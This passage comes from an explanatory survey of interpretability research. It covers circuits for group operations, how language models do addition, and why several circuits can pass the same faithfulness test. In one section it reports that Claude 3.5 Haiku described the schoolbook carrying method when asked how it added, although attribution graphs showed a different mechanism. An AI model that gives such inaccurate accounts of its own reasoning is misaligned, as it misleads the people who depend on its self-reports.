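| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Both columns show the same pattern. Stander and colleagues had considered it especially strong evidence for the coset account that absolute values lowered the loss, since the representation account doesn't predict this. But a ReLU outputs (x + |x|)/2, and according to Wu and colleagues the x/2 parts cancel across the network, so using absolute values doubles the useful signal. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results, though consistent with it, gave it little support.

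### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses, and found structure that links the two accounts. With four cards, each card can be pictured as a corner of a tetrahedron. Every shuffle then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the tetrahedron onto itself. This rotation or reflection is a matrix, as the representation account requires, but it only rearranges the corners, which is where the cosets come from. With five cards, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A basic circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of these points, or 25 in all.

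This also solved the puzzle of why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs at least 5 points and 25 neurons, and the rare one needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues scored each explanation by how much of the network's accuracy it helps to prove. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated how far its logit for the correct answer leads the others. They then used the difference between the real and idealised weights to bound how far apart the two networks' logits can be. If the idealised network leads by 6 on an input and the weight differences can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must be right on that input. If they could reduce it by 8, the bound doesn't show whether the real network is right. The proved accuracy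 is the share of inputs for which the lead is large enough to guarantee a correct answer.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give its exact accuracy without any explanation. A good explanation should come close to that figure with less computation. In the idealised network, the lead is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it.

Across 100 networks trained on five cards, testing every input pair gave an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds. Proofs based on the combined account guaranteed at least 50.4% accuracy on average and took 0.75 seconds. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% every time. That account specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel but allows many choices of values, so the proof had to assume the worst one. The representation account gave no useful bound either, because it does not explain how ReLU units multiply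 matrices.

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% did not fit the combined account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. For the other 55%, the average bound was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's groups had reported, so checking for those properties would not have identified the networks that the combined account failed to explain.

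A tight bound is stronger evidence than high fidelity because it depends on the network's weights, so a rule that reaches the same answers by different steps would be unlikely to produce one. But a bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the fault may lie in how the informal account was turned into a proof. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have made the coset proof more pessimistic than necessary. The method has also been practical only for small networks, and in this case it saved about a second and a half.

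### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in general text, and may be less likely to learn a single neat algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B and three other models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find a circuit in which a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP layers produce the answer. When they set every component outside the circuit to its average activation, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96.

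Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the answers right. Many responded to a recognisable pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and called the combination a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, more of these heuristics support 158 than any other number, though none determines the answer alone.

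They tested this by setting all the neurons of one type to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that matched the type's pattern, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several types that matched a prompt did far more damage than removing the same number from types that did not match. Prompts that the model got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. On the prompts it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer somewhat less total support.

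Other studies have found mechanisms closer to the clock. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. The circles capture repeating properties such as the last digit, and the line captures size. According to *Close enough?* (2026), interventions showed that the helix plays a causal role in addition, where the models combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b. *Close enough?* also describes a 2024 study by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues, in which MLP layers used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and attention layers used fast waves to work out remainders.

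These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers tracks a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to results from 150 to 180 uses information about size. The heuristics describe when individual neurons are active, while the helix describes how the numbers are represented in the input to those neurons. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features contribute but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one systematic calculation or a collection of separately learned rules.

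In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for several kinds of problem. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 8 + 6 in ordinary base 10 to get 14, then gets February from that, rather than adding on a circle of twelve. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the same mechanism handles weekdays and the hours of a 24-hour clock. A set of 28 neurons in one layer computes the sum using wave-like features.

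Feucht and colleagues could shift the answer towards a chosen value by changing these features, but only by making the change ten times its normal strength. They suggest that the features alone may not fully override later computation. A mechanism used for months, weekdays and plain sums is more systematic than a set of unrelated rules, though other neurons could still implement additional rules.

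How a network adds also depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When a sum took up several tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed circular representations of numbers. When the whole sum fitted in one token, several strategies worked, and the training algorithm affected which one the models learned. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that fit in one token and warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

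### What the model says about its own method

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, an estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to determine the answer, 95. This split fits well with the division between slow and fast waves, and with heuristics for ranges and remainders.

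When asked how it had reached its answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. This method gives the right answer to every sum, so the description has high fidelity to any model that adds well. The description is also partly right about one step, because the exact path does work out the last digit. But the paths Lindsey and colleagues found combine that digit with an estimate rather than carrying the one. The model was trained on many human explanations of addition, and it could give the usual one without any access to its own steps.

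An attribution graph can miss parts of a computation, so it can't rule out a carry elsewhere in the model. Sutter and colleagues searched for a carry variable in Llama-3.1 and found only a spurious one, but longer sums may be different. *Close enough?* describes work by Wen and colleagues on sums of around ten digits, where errors tend to be off by one because noise pushes a hidden carry signal across a digit boundary.

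### Which tests separated the rivals

Ablating whole components did not settle these disputes, because the competing explanations mostly involve the same components. The clock and pizza algorithms both need circular representations, the matrix and coset explanations rely on many of the same neurons, and a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 could be using either heuristics or a helix. Researchers made progress when they measured something that should differ between the explanations, such as the effect of a − b on the correct logit or the correlation between neurons' output weights. The proved bounds added a different kind of test, in which explanations did worse if they left a step unexplained.

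A comparable test for language models could examine which numbers individual neurons fail to respond to. If a neuron for numbers ending in 8 follows a wave with a period of 10, its response should fall off smoothly for nearby digits and repeat at 18, 28 and 38. If the neuron instead reflects a separately learned rule, it could miss 28 only because that number was rare in the training text.

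## Why several circuits can pass the same test, and what can be guaranteed

Zhong and colleagues could tell the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm because they had a formula for each. Most circuit studies end with one explanation and a good score, which doesn't show how many other explanations would have scored just as well.

### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network with one on/off input, X. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is on if A or B is on. The output therefore always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

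To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0 and compare its answers with the full network's. The circuits {A} and {B} both pass because each component copies X on its own, and {A, B} passes because it is the whole network. Only the empty circuit fails. If we prefer small circuits, we can rule out {A, B}, but nothing favours {A} over {B}, because swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged.

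Interventions on A separate all three circuits. A circuit that doesn't contain A ignores these interventions.

| | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | X | X | 1 |
| {A} | X | 0 | 1 |
| {B} | X | X | X |
| {A, B} | X | X | 1 |

Setting A to 0 shows that {A} is incomplete, because the network still answers correctly through B. Setting A to 1 shows that {B} is incomplete too. Only {A, B} matches the network every time, so the preference for small circuits had ruled out the correct one.

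An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. In this example, faithfulness scores alone don't identify the circuit, but adding interventions on A does. Adding tests can shrink the set of explanations that pass them all but can't enlarge it.

Whether a circuit passes also depends on the kind of ablation. If we replace B's value with its value on another input, {A} sometimes outputs 1 when X is off, so it fails. But many circuit studies take the replacement values from corrupted prompts. If X is on in every clean prompt and off in every corrupted one, all three circuits pass again.

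GPT-2 small has similar redundancy, since its backup name movers take over when an experimenter ablates the regular ones. In a large network, it is also harder to know which interventions to try, especially if a backup pathway works only in some contexts.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each. Like P and Q, it had learned to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

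| What they counted | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Gives the right answers after they delete every unit and connection outside it | 85 |
| Ways to read a circuit as logic gates | Each unit's activations divide into 0s and 1s that fit its gate | 536 per circuit, on average |
| Ways to place two chosen formulas in the network | 100% interchange accuracy | 159, including some for each formula |

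The total is about 45,700 explanations, but many of them differ less than you would expect from the total. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another network of the same size. We can infer from the boundaries they give that one unit in that circuit has three levels of activation: low when both inputs are on, middle when one is on, and high when both are off. If we draw the line between 0 and 1 below the middle level, the unit detects "not both on", and if we draw it above, the unit detects "neither on". The ambiguity comes from forcing three levels into two values. The unit has a single natural reading as a count of the inputs that are off.

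Other readings differ only on combinations that never occur. Suppose one unit is on when two inputs are not both on, and another is on when neither input is on. The second unit can't be on without the first, so a later unit that takes input from both could be an "or" gate or a copy of the first unit. An experimenter could tell these readings apart by forcing the second unit on and the first off, but the network never enters that state by itself.

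The interchange test was stricter. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for the task on this second network, and only four passed: Q's formula, Q's formula with both intermediate variables negated and placed in the same units, and two that repeat a step. P's formula was not among the four. The test therefore nearly identified the algorithm, but it did not identify the algorithm's location, because two different units could each serve as "x1 or x2".

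The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits, and the median number of formula placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

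Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The same may happen in language models, which have to share their components among many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that they trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Each can be combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

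### Evidence from larger models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether a search returns the same circuit twice. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, in which EAP-IG found markedly different circuits when the prompts were paraphrased. Such a change could mean that several circuits work equally well, that the estimates are noisy, or that the model processes the paraphrases differently.

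Agreement between repeated extractions should be compared with agreement between random circuits. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits repeatedly from one version of their proof-writing transformer, which has about 416 million parameters. They took the ten highest-scoring groups of connections in each circuit and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of groups they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random circuits of the same size. However, the order in which the extractions ranked the connections agreed more than chance would predict.

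In their comparison of two versions of the transformer, the overlap in attention heads fell from 0.67 to 0.03 when they broke ties at random. This doesn't show that either version has several circuits, because the two versions may use different ones. More direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues (2026). According to Sheng and Fu, Chen's team penalised a search for returning circuits that overlapped with earlier ones, and found structurally different circuits that were each faithful on the same task.

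Some explanations would also fit a network that has learned nothing. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

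The equivalent test for a neural network is to randomise its weights, run the same analysis, and repeat this many times. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

For example, if 7 of 100 random networks do as well, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for probes that use BERT's activations to predict whether a film review is positive. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes trained on random networks at any layer. Much of the information was already in the words and remained after random processing.

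In 2024, Shi and colleagues applied hypothesis tests to circuits, building on criteria such as faithfulness. Such tests can reject an explanation that would fit almost anything, but they can't distinguish {A} from {B}, since both circuits reproduce the network's answers perfectly and would beat the same random networks by the same margin.

### What is hard to compute

A search can also fail because it would take too long. Any logical formula made of "or" clauses joined by "and" can be turned into a network of threshold units, with one hidden unit for each clause and an output that is on when every hidden unit is on. For the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3", the hidden unit has weights 1, −1 and 1, and a bias of 0.5.

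The rule "always answer no" has 100% fidelity over all inputs only if no input satisfies the formula. Deciding whether some input satisfies it is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Finding the shortest exact list of if-then rules for "yes" is at least as hard, because that list is empty exactly when no input satisfies the formula. Golea published hardness results for rule extraction in 1996.

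*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites a 2025 proof by Adolfi and colleagues that finding minimal circuits is intractable. The difficulty depends on what "minimal" means. Adolfi and colleagues also introduced a weaker goal, the *quasi-minimal* circuit, which Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. This is a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. Binary search finds one by deleting large blocks of components and testing the result, and the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. For the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, about 15 tests are enough. The resulting circuit could still contain thousands of edges that do nothing.

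These hardness results concern the worst case. They don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases, and they don't rule out good approximations. Extra assumptions can also make a problem easier, as when they let the distillation algorithm find decision trees in polynomial time. In practice, the results mean that someone who uses a fast search method usually can't know how much smaller the smallest faithful circuit is than the one they found.

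The difficulty of searching for circuits is a separate problem from several circuits passing the same test. A complete search of the network with components A and B is easy, and it still finds three circuits that pass.

### Accepting a class of explanations

One response is to stop expecting a single explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a network agree under every intervention anyone cares about, the choice between them may not matter either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. For the network with pathways A and B, a researcher who had only faithfulness scores would report that either pathway is sufficient and that the evidence doesn't show which ones the network uses.

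*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines such a class by treating two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its algorithm estimates equivalence from activations, as described earlier. In one test, networks with known programs had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. 100 different networks implemented each program.

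Networks with the same program received high scores. The average score between different sorting programs was 0.43, compared with 0.01 between a sorting program and a counting program. The method can therefore detect similar programs as well as identical ones, which is useful if the evidence can't support finer distinctions.

However, the algorithm needs information about which parts of a network can be altered without changing the mechanism, and for the indirect-object task this information came from published circuits. If those circuits are incomplete, the class will be wrong. For example, someone who believed {A} was the whole circuit would treat B as free to vary, but setting B to 1 changes the network's answer whenever X is off.

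### Proving that a circuit is faithful

A faithfulness score covers only the inputs in a sample. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output stays close to its network's over a continuous region, such as every image whose pixels differ slightly from a given image's. They connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, then use a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. A circuit passes if the difference can't exceed a chosen tolerance anywhere in the region.

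They compared circuits found with this test to circuits found by checking only sample images. Both searches removed one component at a time by setting it to zero, and left it out if the circuit still passed. The components were neurons in the handwritten-digit task and image filters in the other tasks.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
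|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold over their regions by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second. The proofs depend on verification programs that can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so the method is limited to small image classifiers.

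A proof over inputs would not settle the choice between {A} and {B}, because both give the right answer for every input when the missing component is set to 0. Hadad and colleagues also prove that the circuit still gives the right answer when the components outside it take any values that inputs in a region can produce. This second property rules out {A}, since B could be on while X is off.

Even both guarantees together can leave rivals. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with two inputs and six components, whose output is on when an odd number of the components are on:

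- v1 copies x2.
- v2 and v3 both copy x1.
- v4 and v5 are both on when exactly one input is on.
- v6 is always off.

The effects of v2 and v3 cancel, as do those of v4 and v5, so the output equals x2. The circuit {v1} produces this output by itself. The circuit {v2, v4} does too, and removing either component breaks it. If all the components outside one of these circuits take their values from another input, those values also cancel, so both circuits pass both tests.

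The smallest circuit, {v1}, is unique here, but it omits four components that affect the output. Switching v2 by hand changes the network's answer, and {v1} doesn't predict this. A stricter test would let each outside component take its value from a different input. The values would then no longer cancel, and the smallest circuit to pass would consist of v1 to v5, all the components that ever influence the answer.

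### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

Anani and colleagues guarantee a different property, which is that a circuit stays the same when someone makes small changes to the examples used to find it. They delete examples at random, run an ordinary search on those that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if they can be confident that the search selects it with a probability above a threshold τ. If the probability of deleting each example is d, the decision about that component is then guaranteed to survive r changes to the data, where

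r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(d), rounded down

With τ at 0.95 and d at 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example. Larger data sets allowed guarantees for up to 59 changes. The guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence. Because the runs can share calculations, the procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

The method works on larger networks than formal verification does, including GPT-2 small and ResNet-101, a standard image classifier. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit contained 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, compared with 30% for the circuit from EAP-IG alone. Both circuits answered every test prompt correctly. For completing date ranges, the certified circuit contained 1% of the edges, compared with 4% for EAP-IG alone.

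Stability helps other researchers find the same circuit, but it doesn't make the circuit complete. Suppose a search of the network with A and B returns {A} half the time and {B} the other half. Neither component reaches the threshold, so the certified circuit is empty. If the search always breaks ties in favour of A, the certified circuit is {A}, which is stable but leaves out B.

The image results also need care because the certified circuits often disagreed with the network. Anani and colleagues found a circuit for each class of picture and measured how often it recognised pictures of that class. The certified circuits were right on 95% of ordinary pictures, compared with 78% for the full network, ResNet-101. On a collection of especially difficult pictures, the circuits were right 94% of the time and the network 7%, so they gave the same answer on at most 13% of those pictures.

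Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that their method removes misleading features, and pictures of what individual neurons respond to partly support this. In the circuit for digital watches, the neurons they kept responded to watch faces, while many of those they dropped responded to hands and wrists. But a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on pictures of crocodiles. Zhou's objection to explanations that are more accurate than the networks they explain also applies here.

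### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Scientists' data usually fit more than one theory, but they still choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can do the same with explanations of networks by using explanatory virtues, which are properties that tend to indicate truth. They draw these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science. A good explanation should be accurate, simple and consistent, connect many observations, and succeed on data that nobody had when it was proposed. Where possible, it should also appeal to general laws.

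Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is that an explanation should be hard to vary. If one can adjust an explanation to fit any new result, its fit is worth little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with the score

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this score. Adding a special exception for each surprising result would raise the accuracy but also the complexity.

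They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, general principles, and connections between observations. They think compact proofs, such as the proved bounds for group networks, are promising because these proofs take many of the virtues into account.

This reply is persuasive when rival explanations differ in quality. Many of the readings that Méloux and colleagues found have redundant gates, and a preference for simplicity would rule these out. But {A} and {B} are equally simple, so it would not favor either one, nor would any other preference that treats the two components alike.

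Choosing the simplest explanation can also mean choosing the wrong one. Before anyone intervenes on A, {A} looks better than {A, B} because it fits just as well with fewer parts. Requiring explanations to succeed on new data corrects this, but only after someone sets A to 0. Different measures of simplicity can also rank explanations differently, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation.

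### Usefulness and full reverse engineering

On a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control a network. Wu and colleagues made this argument in the dispute over patches that open an unused pathway, pointing out that variables found by distributed alignment search remain useful for both. A practical advantage of this view is that researchers can compare an explanation with simpler tools on a task that matters, without first agreeing on what counts as the true mechanism.

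Tests of usefulness still need controls, because an interpretability tool might help someone detect errors only by passing on information from the input. A randomised network would then help just as much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which favours the pragmatic view, therefore recommends random baselines and estimates of uncertainty for these tests too.

The more ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network implements. Supporters of this aim can accept everything Méloux and colleagues found and conclude that the tests need to be stricter. They have an advantage over most scientists because they can record every activation in a network, set any of them by hand, and repeat the experiment as often as they like. A full account of the algorithm could answer questions that nobody had in mind when choosing the tests.

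The two aims can lead to the same experiment. Someone who only wants to predict the answers of the network with A and B can use {A}. Someone who wants to switch the behaviour off has a purely practical reason to know about B. If they delete only A because a faithful circuit contained nothing else, the network will still give the same answers.
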